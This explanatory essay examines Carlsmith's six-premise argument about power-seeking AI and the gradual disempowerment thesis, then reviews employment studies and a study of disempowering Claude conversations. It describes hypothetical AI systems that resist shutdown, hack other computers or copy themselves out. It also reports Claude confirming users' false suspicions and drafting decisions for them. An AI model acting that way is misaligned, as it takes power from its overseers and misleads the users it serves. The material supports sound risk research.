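# Gradual disempowerment through delegation and the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

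## The six-premise argument and its terms

Much of the worry about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is that a capable AI system will gain power its designers never meant it to have, and that people will fail to take that power back. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out this worry as an argument with six premises and assigned a probability to each. Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version less than half as long as the original, for a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. Philosophers still dispute the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats it as a leading formulation of the case for concern but challenges one of its main supports.

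In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors described a different way humanity could lose its influence, in which people and institutions hand their functions to AI step by step and no AI seeks power. Whether Carlsmith's premises can describe such an outcome depends on how he defines their terms, several of which are narrower than they sound.

### The premises

The argument covers the years up to 2070. In words close to Carlsmith's own, it runs:

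1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This power-seeking will scale up until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
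6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. For premise 4, Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems are to seek power in a world where people can build powerful agents, have strong reasons to build them, and find misaligned ones much easier to make than aligned ones. Someone who thinks premise 3 is probably false can therefore still think premise 4 is very likely given premise 3.

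Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the premises as six separate claims, which is simpler for his purposes. But in the conditional chain, a future in which any premise is false adds nothing to the final probability, however badly that future turns out. Carlsmith recognized this and described his total as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, if someone built and released a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, premise 2 would be false and the total would exclude any catastrophe that followed.

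The short wording also omits some thresholds. Carlsmith used "high-impact" to mean something like a trillion dollars of total damage from all the systems involved, at 2021 prices, or about six Hurricane Katrinas. Premise 5 also concerns the systems' combined effect, so it could be true without any single AI taking over the world. Many systems, each seeking power for its own ends, could together leave people with none.

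Carlsmith took the last premise's idea of an existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Extinction is the obvious case, but an event can qualify without anybody dying. The disempowerment Carlsmith had in mind is permanent and also unintentional, a qualification the six short sentences leave out.

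### Which systems the argument is about

"Powerful and agentic in the relevant sense" means advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith called a system with all three properties an APS system.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at that level, bring real power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system can be hopeless at everything else. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough to qualify, because the program may not be choosing its outputs to bring about any result. Strategic awareness means that the system's model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping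 power. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans very well, but it is not an APS system because its model of the world covers only the game of Go.

Carlsmith gives the toy example of an automated chief executive built from separate components. One proposes plans for the company, another forecasts how each plan would affect long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks for other systems. No component runs the company on its own, but together they plan for it using a broad model of the world. If the combination also beats the best human executives at strategy, it is an APS system. The "system" in the premises can therefore be a combination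 of unremarkable parts. Carlsmith sets no condition on its internal workings, and requires only that it behave enough like a planner that one can predict what it will do by treating it as one.

### Misaligned behaviour and misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith used "misaligned" for behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Such behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a poor presentation. AI could also go badly in many ways that don't involve misalignment in this sense. For example, a trading system might try to make money for its owners but lose it by misjudging a share price. Nobody intended the loss, but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system had the right objective and pursued it badly.

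Carlsmith mostly left the word "intended" vague. He assumed that designers generally do not intend their systems to lie, steal, harm people or resist shutdown. He also counted power-seeking as unintended when a developer thinks it quite likely, does not want it, and releases the system anyway, though he admitted that he had no principled way to draw the line. The same difficulty arises whenever people foresee an outcome and go ahead.

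Plenty of misaligned behaviour poses no threat to humanity as a whole, and Carlsmith used an electrical grid to show why. The designers of an AI system want it to supply towns A and B. Because of a flaw in its objectives, the system sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This is misaligned, and for the people of town B it may be very harmful. But the system has not tried to get any more power than it had, or to hold on to what it has. It would be doing so if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. That would be misaligned power-seeking: active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. (Power here is, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money, computing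 capacity and social influence are all examples.)

Carlsmith gave two reasons for building the argument around power-seeking rather than harm in general. A system that never seeks power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows. It also will not resist losing that power when people try to stop it, so he found it much harder to see why they would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. The second reason depends on people still being willing and able to correct the problem.

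Premise 3 also depends heavily on the term "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will actually receive. For example, a warehouse system that would copy itself to an outside server if it came across an unlocked administrator account is practically PS-aligned if it never comes across one. It is not *fully* PS-aligned, which would require good behaviour on every physically possible input. Practical alignment therefore depends partly on a system's surroundings, and an operator can improve it by controlling the inputs the system receives as well as by changing the system.

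In these terms, premise 3 is that it will be much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned once deployed than to develop ones that would not be but still look worth deploying, perhaps to people who do not know the difference.

### Why a system might seek power

Nobody in the grid example told the system to want power, so the argument needs a reason to expect that it would. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so an agent that reasons well about means and ends will tend to pursue them whatever its final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives staying in existence as perhaps the most obvious case, since an agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Resources and information also help with a very wide range of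 goals, and all of these are forms of power or routes to it. Carlsmith's own version is more limited. He argues that if an APS system is already misaligned and planning towards a bad objective, we should by default expect misaligned power-seeking as well. As a rudimentary illustration, he cited an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The rewards depended only on seeing and not being seen, yet the hiders learned to grab the ramps and lock them away, because the seekers could use them to get over the walls.

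The predictive value of this idea is disputed. Tarsney makes the idea precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he also proves that no measure of power that makes this claim true can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations the claim predicts nothing unless one already knows what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

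Thorstad is more sceptical. He argues that showing power would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An artificial agent might hold back for similar reasons. Carlsmith had acknowledged a similar possibility, that the grid system might plan cleverly on behalf of town A but never consider plans that involve seizing power. He thought, however, that it would be delicate work to train a system that understood the uses of power and consistently ignored them.

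Thorstad seems right, as far as his point goes, that usefulness alone does not establish premise 5 and that the argument needs a further claim about how badly misaligned the systems are. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 lose much of their support. This would not weaken an account in which people give the power away, because that account does not depend on any claim about what AI systems want.

### The probabilities

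In April 2021, Carlsmith assigned a probability of 65 per cent to premise 1, 80 to premise 2, 40 to premise 3, 65 to premise 4, 40 to premise 5 and 95 to premise 6, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 5 per cent that all six hold.

Most of Carlsmith's hope lay in premises 3 and 5, each of which he put at 40 per cent. On premise 3, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many bad systems before anybody deployed them. On premise 5, he saw a very big gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human power, with time for frightened governments and companies to respond in between. He treated all the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

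In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His later remarks are not directly comparable with his 2021 and 2022 figures. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, posted in November 2025, he put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future, but that statement has no 2070 deadline and is not confined to the six-premise scenario. The 2021 total is confined to that scenario, and Carlsmith said explicitly that it excluded scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those where AI empowers the wrong people.

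In another version of the electrical grid example, the system works. It supplies both towns in every storm, follows every instruction, and would shut down if anybody asked. The company finds that it makes better decisions than the engineers and gives it one decision after another, until nobody on the staff could run the grid without it. This is delegation, in which people or institutions give an AI system a task or decision that people used to perform. The system ends up with a good deal of power over both towns without ever trying to get any. Carlsmith's premises describe how humanity could lose its power to systems that take it, which leaves the question of what happens to the argument if people hand the power over instead.

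## How handing functions to AI could end human influence

A company that has handed its whole electrical grid to an AI system would find it hard to run the grid itself again, but it could hire engineers who work elsewhere. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if most of a society did the same at about the same time, until there were few engineers left to hire and little reason to train more. They call this process gradual disempowerment and argue that the loss of human influence could be permanent.

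The authors posted the argument in January 2025 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, as a position paper. Papers of this kind argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The case therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons with history, and researchers have only recently begun to measure whether anything of the kind is happening. In outline, it makes six claims:

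1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people a good deal of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
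5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Unlike Carlsmith, Kulveit and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the steps of their argument. Only claims 3 and 4 mention AI. A program that reads X-rays well and cheaply can replace radiologists whether or not it has goals, although some critics think the serious versions of the scenario require misaligned AI.

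### Why institutions serve people now

*Societal alignment* is the degree to which an economy, culture or state produces what people want. Carlsmith instead uses "alignment" to describe the behaviour of AI systems. An economy can serve people badly even if every AI system in it does what its owner asked.

Societal alignment is explicit when people maintain it through acts such as voting or refusing to buy things they dislike. It is implicit when it comes from the system's need for human labour and thought. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools and clinics even if no voter demands them, and a hospital that needs nurses has to offer terms they will accept. In both cases, people benefit because the institution needs them, without anyone having to control it.

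Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is weaker than it looks. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. Freedom and private property turned out to be best for growth, so states that allowed both became richer and stronger than states that did not.

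This reading of history is contestable. People also won rights through strikes, revolts and persuasion, and many states now support citizens who will never work. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a strike threatens only someone who needs the work, and nearly every group that has won concessions by explicit action had labour, taxes or soldiers to withhold. The thesis requires only that implicit alignment explain enough of what states do for people that losing it would matter, which seems plausible.

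### The economy

Most people get their share of what the economy produces by selling their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, wages fall or jobs disappear, and people have less to spend. They also lose influence over what gets made, because consumer demand determines much of what a market economy produces. Companies make shoes that fit human feet because people buy them. If a growing part of all spending came from automated companies buying materials and machinery from one another, production would shift toward what those companies order.

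Economists' well-known reply to fears of mass unemployment is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, the number of machines is limited, so it is more profitable to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. Duvenaud accepts that in principle there will always be some wage at which a person is worth employing. But employing people has costs besides the wage, such as supervising them and correcting their mistakes, and those costs can exceed the value of the work. Few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines might eventually do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person. Comparative advantage implies that people would still have some work, but not that they could live on the pay.

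Duvenaud imagines AI replacing human workers even in a civilisation where everyone is fond of them and would like to keep them. Giving an operation to a human surgeon when a machine would be safer would risk the patient's life, so a hospital's managers would be right to choose the machine. Similarly, a company that kept human staff out of loyalty would lose business to a less sentimental competitor, and after a while its loyalty would make little difference.

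Expectations could speed this up. It takes around 20 years to raise and educate a skilled worker, while a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the computers. Investors, universities and students who expect AI to take over an occupation will put less money and time into training for it, possibly well before AI is good enough to do the job. Fewer people then become good at it, which makes the AI look better by comparison and makes returning to human workers more expensive.

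*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the change may begin with people who use AI, before anyone has to compete with AI working alone. The study connects this idea to the 2025 thesis. If teams of people and AI assistants outperform people working without AI, but produce work that reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work would drift away from those values. Counting jobs would not reveal this drift, because every team would still include a person.

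### Culture

Wiblin thought the cultural part of the thesis was probably the most original and the hardest to understand. Ideas, norms and stories compete for attention, and until now they have all needed people to hold and spread them. This has loosely limited how bad a culture can get, because groups whose norms left them unable to feed, defend or reproduce themselves tended to die out or adopt the norms of more successful groups. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The sect died out, though a crusade against it was a major cause.

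Duvenaud thinks that wealth and the spread of one global culture have already weakened this kind of selection. AI could weaken it much further. Systems that write, compose and talk to one another could pass ideas along without a person in between, so an idea could spread widely even if it didn't benefit people, or harmed them. People will also spend more time talking to AI systems, so they will get more of their culture from them. Duvenaud sees signs that people already recognise this. They used to fight over the wording of Wikipedia articles, and now they argue about how a chatbot should describe a controversial subject.

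His example of the fourth claim, that AI will pursue bad rewards more effectively, also comes from culture. Viewers often regret the hours they spend on short videos made to catch their attention, and the creators know it. But a creator who switches to longer educational films gets fewer views. Giving each creator an obedient AI assistant would not change what the market pays for, so the assistants would probably just make better clickbait.

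The example supports the claim that AI can follow its instructions and still make an existing problem worse. But the thesis is weakest when it moves from clickbait to the much larger problem of a culture that works against human survival. People often drop fashions and beliefs that make them miserable, and they could presumably do the same with ideas from machines, provided they noticed.

### The state

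A government that depends on taxes from wages damages itself if it ruins its workers. If most of its revenue came from taxing the profits of AI companies, it would have much less to lose by ignoring everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil. On the usual account, such governments tax their citizens lightly and concede little to them in return.

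Norway is the obvious counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its people can outlast that need, at least for some decades. This counts against the thesis, but the comparison understates how much could change with AI. Even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, police officers, clerks and doctors, so no existing country shows what happens when a state stops needing people for almost anything.

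Security forces are probably the most important of these. A ruler who wants to put down a revolt has to find soldiers who will obey, and soldiers have sometimes refused. An automated force would remove this check by obeying every instruction from the legal authorities. Law could change less noticeably. If AI systems drafted the rules, applied them and settled disputes faster than people could follow, citizens might keep all their legal rights but struggle to find out what the law was or how to use it.

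Duvenaud adds a reason why governments might come to see their citizens as a nuisance. People without jobs, living on state payments, would have plenty of free time and could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments. Politics would become unstable, with much more at stake for everyone. A government that gave in to every campaign might also fall behind foreign rivals that did not, so governments would have a reason to keep people out of important decisions.

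*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people still have votes and formal authority, but actual power lies with automated processes that their participation doesn't affect. Delegation leads there through a feedback loop. Officials see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at governing and become worse at it, which makes further delegation look reasonable and the arrangement harder to challenge.

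### When one remedy depends on another

The natural response to falling wages is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. People would then have an income because the government had decided to pay it, rather than because employers needed their work. Their protection would depend on politics instead of the economy, at a time when the state's own reasons to look after them were getting weaker. The companies would have the motive and the money to lobby against the tax. If people relied on public opinion to keep the government generous, they would in turn depend on a culture that AI systems were increasingly producing.

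The authors expect the three domains to reinforce one another. Economic power influences laws and public debate, and changes in law and culture then give companies more freedom to replace people. Redistribution may still be a good idea. It fails as a remedy only if the state is also drifting away from human influence, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth claim, that trouble in one system worsens trouble in the others. If people kept their influence over one of the three domains, they could use it to repair the other two.

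People might also see disempowerment coming and fail to stop it. Duvenaud compares this to how companies become more bureaucratic as they age, which keeps happening even though everybody recognises the process. He thinks good advice from AI systems is the biggest reason for hope, because people who understand their situation have a better chance of coordinating, but he doubts that it will be enough. One reason is that a government may not want its citizens to have AI systems that are really good at organising protests against it.

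### Losing influence and losing everything

The thesis covers two outcomes, one much worse than the other. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, and might be healthier and richer than anybody alive today, but lose their share of influence over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome of this kind, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but no longer have any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and gives accumulated delegation as one possible route to it. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure even basic needs such as food and shelter.

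Relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence, could lead to them losing what they need to survive. Keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land, water and energy, and an economy that no longer depended on people might have more profitable uses for them. People without influence could object but couldn't make anyone listen. Relative disempowerment might instead last indefinitely, if whatever runs the economy kept providing for people, either by continuing past practice or because its instructions required it. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result, but the step from losing influence to losing food needs its own argument, since a very rich economy could feed everybody with a small fraction of its output.

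### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of the thesis predate 2025. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning would make measurable goals much easier to achieve, and that pursuing them would slowly crowd out what people actually want. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, so a police force that optimised hard for the number might end up suppressing complaints. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction, which he called "going out with a whimper". He described this as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think a similar decline could happen even if people solved that problem.

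Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described the relationship between people and AI as delegation. They noted that most safety research had looked at one person delegating to one system. Once such an arrangement works, other people want a share in the system and other companies copy it, and soon many people are delegating to many systems whose combined effect nobody has planned. In one of their scenarios, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions and come to sustain an economy entirely without people, who then have nothing to trade for influence. In another, people grow mentally and physically weaker because machines do everything for them. Critch and Krueger were concerned with extinction because machines do not need the oxygen, clean water and narrow range of temperatures that people need. An industry that nobody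 can stop could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such a trigger or collapse, even if the economy grew every year and each new system did the job better than the people it replaced.

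The closest forerunner is a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. In the story, software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find they can use it to automate most of their own jobs. Living standards rise in almost every country, and many laid-off workers get enough severance pay to retire. Some companies insist on keeping human workers at the centre of their operations, but they fall behind because they cannot match their automated competitors' prices.

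Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then begin to trade mostly with one another, because automated companies close deals faster. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside and so has no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People cannot agree on when to slow it down. By the time people are certain that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

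### A worked example

The part of the story about companies that keep human workers is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that firms in which a person reviews every important decision have 90 per cent of a market, and firms that leave the reviewing to AI have the other 10 per cent. The firms without human review can act faster, so each year their sales grow by a constant factor *g* relative to the sales of the reviewing firms. With *g* at 1.1, for instance, reviewing firms might grow by 5 per cent a year and their rivals by 15.5 per cent. After *t* years, the reviewing firms' share of the market is

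90 / (90 + 10 × *g*^*t*)

which gives the following percentages:

| Years | Share if *g* is 1.1 | Share if *g* is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 78 | 59 |
| 20 | 57 | 19 |
| 30 | 34 | 4 |

The reviewing firms lose their majority after about 23 years in one case and 12 in the other. A smaller advantage only delays this, since any constant factor above 1 eventually takes their share towards zero. Human review becomes rare in the market even though no firm in the model gives it up. The reviewing firms need not shrink. If they grow by 5 per cent a year, they are more than four times their original size after 30 years, even in the case where their share has fallen to 4 per cent.

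The weakest assumption is that the advantage stays constant. At a factor of 1.2, firms without review grow 237-fold relative to the others in 30 years, and few competitive advantages last that long or produce so large a gap. The model also assumes that human review brings a firm no benefit. Review catches mistakes, and one disaster at an unreviewed firm could send customers and insurers back to its rivals. Governments could require review by law, as they already require human pilots on airliners. The model leaves out public resistance, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers a fault of the whole thesis. However, it also leaves out reviewing firms that see their share falling and drop review themselves, which would make the change faster.

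The example also leaves out who owns the firms. If people own all of them and can replace the AI systems that run them, ending human review across 96 per cent of the market would greatly change how business works, but people would still have a lot of influence. They would be disempowered only if ownership stopped giving them real control, perhaps because they no longer understood what their companies were doing or could not change it without ruining the companies. The example therefore supports the claim about competitive pressure but does not settle the larger claim about human influence.

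### The pure delegation case

Most of these stories contain some AI that has gone wrong. Christiano's systems manipulate people, and the companies in the production web end up pursuing objectives that nobody would have chosen. To find out whether Carlsmith's premises can describe a loss of influence through delegation alone, it helps to have a case with no such systems in it. The *pure delegation case* has four stipulations:

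1. Every AI system follows its instructions.
2. No AI system resists shutdown.
3. People approve each step.
4. Human influence still ends.

Following instructions here means doing what the people who gave them intended, without exploiting loose wording, though the instructions themselves can be short-sighted. The second stipulation applies to every system at every stage, including those that run armies and power stations, so none will resist if engineers come to disconnect it.

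Approval means that whoever has the authority to hand over a function does so willingly, without being deceived or threatened by any AI system. A hospital board approves automated surgery, a parliament approves an automated tax office, and a family decides to let an AI system manage its savings. Nobody is asked to approve all these steps together, and many of the people who agreed to one step might have voted against the combination.

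The fourth stipulation is demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. A temporary loss of control is not enough, and neither is dependence alone. People in rich countries already depend completely on electrical grids, and this has not disempowered them.

The second and fourth stipulations are in some tension, because people who can switch a system off seem to have some power left. The stipulations are consistent only if switching it off is not a realistic way to regain influence. That could be true if nobody still knew how to run the grid, and towns A and B would go without heat and clean water for years while people learned. The case assumes this situation and does not show that it would arise, so it can test whether Carlsmith's terms apply to such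 a future, but it is not evidence that the future is likely.

Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually at first, until much of the military runs without them or they have lost touch with how the state works. Something faster, such as a coup, would then follow. The 2025 paper argued that people could end up in much the same position even without a coup.

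## What has been measured so far

The early stages of the pure delegation case should be observable, even though its end can't be observed in advance. Companies should be using more AI, some workers should be losing jobs or pay, and eventually institutions should respond less to what people want. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, the company that runs the electrical grid could use AI for every decision and keep all its engineers on full salary. Surveys would then find a huge change in AI use but none in wages, and they wouldn't measure whether the engineers could still overrule the system.

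Use is the easiest of these to measure. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) at the start of 2026. Their figure comes from a survey of about 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank. The French Treasury's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), still describes adoption as modest. Both could be right, since a firm counts as a user whether it drafts a few emails with AI or lets AI set its prices. The survey found use mainly in support functions. Adoption figures cannot show a loss of influence, or distinguish firms that chose AI freely from firms whose managers had been misled by an AI system.

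### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

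The study found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

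This gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and little of it from letting more of them go. The change showed up in headcount, not in base pay. The study also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. These data distinguish requests that hand over a task from requests for help with one, which is as close as the labour-market research comes to measuring delegation. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mostly ask for help.

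Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the findings do not establish that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. It is also wider in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study that reported a 16 per cent decline, called the attribution to AI flawed. Some evidence does point to AI, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

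France shows a similar pattern in quite different records. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, looked at hires and departures on permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives their main figures for people aged 21 to 29, as changes since November 2022:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
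|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Departures from permanent jobs | down 23% | down 6% |

Employers make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the gap in hiring between exposed and less exposed ones is smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

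Hiring can fall this far without much change in the total because people who have jobs are staying in them, as the second row of the table shows. The occupation therefore looks stable while fewer newcomers get in. This may matter more for the disempowerment thesis than a wave of layoffs would, because a later return to human labour would need experienced workers, and fewer people are now starting the careers that produce them.

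Canadian researchers are less inclined to blame AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. This is consistent with the American results, since total employment grew in the ADP sample too. The disagreement is over young workers. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had growing trouble finding work compared with others, while rates of losing or leaving a job stayed about equal. However, it was explaining a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, and ChatGPT was released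 only in late 2022, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with generative AI.

All these studies count jobs, hires and departures, which don't directly measure influence. A young programmer who can't find work will probably lose income, but can still vote, complain, organise or start a company. The studies also could not detect misaligned power-seeking. People made the hiring decisions, which fits willing delegation, but the payroll records would look the same if an AI system had persuaded the managers to make those decisions to serve its own goals.

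Labour's share of income, the part of national income that people receive for working rather than for owning things, would be a better test of the economic part of the thesis. It should fall a long way if AI replaces workers on a large scale. But in the United States the share was already lower in the 2010s than in 2000, so a further fall would not by itself point to AI. The share also doesn't measure who makes the decisions.

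### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. The other two were at Anthropic.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human grader's. With only four levels, this is a fairly easy test to pass, so the rates below are best read as orders of magnitude.

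The model graded each conversation for three things that could go wrong:

- *Reality distortion*: the user may come away with false beliefs. In one common pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were plotting against them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves a moral judgement to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
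- *Action distortion*: the user hands over a decision or act that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The grades are for potential distortion because researchers can rarely tell from a single conversation what the user did next. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though each still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. In some conversations, users had clearly acted on a false belief or regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and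 of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said that the words had not been their own.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up around 40 per cent of all use.

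To study trends and user opinions, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June. The study does not determine the cause. New models came out at about that time, but the people giving ratings may also have changed or become more willing to confide in Claude.

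Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality, value judgement or action distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs of actual value judgement or action distortion, where users could see what had happened, scored well below average. Those with signs of actual reality distortion still scored above average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false.

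This matters because AI companies train assistants towards replies that score highly on a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would favour. To test whether this encourages disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision. They generated 32 replies to each and selected those that a standard preference model scored highest. This selection did little to change how common disempowering replies were, which suggests that the usual training neither creates the tendency nor removes it.

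Of the studies here, *Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring a loss of influence, but it measures people's influence over their own beliefs and choices, not over companies or governments. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. A generation of programmers who forgot how to program might not count as disempowered either. The paper acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the distortion it measures.

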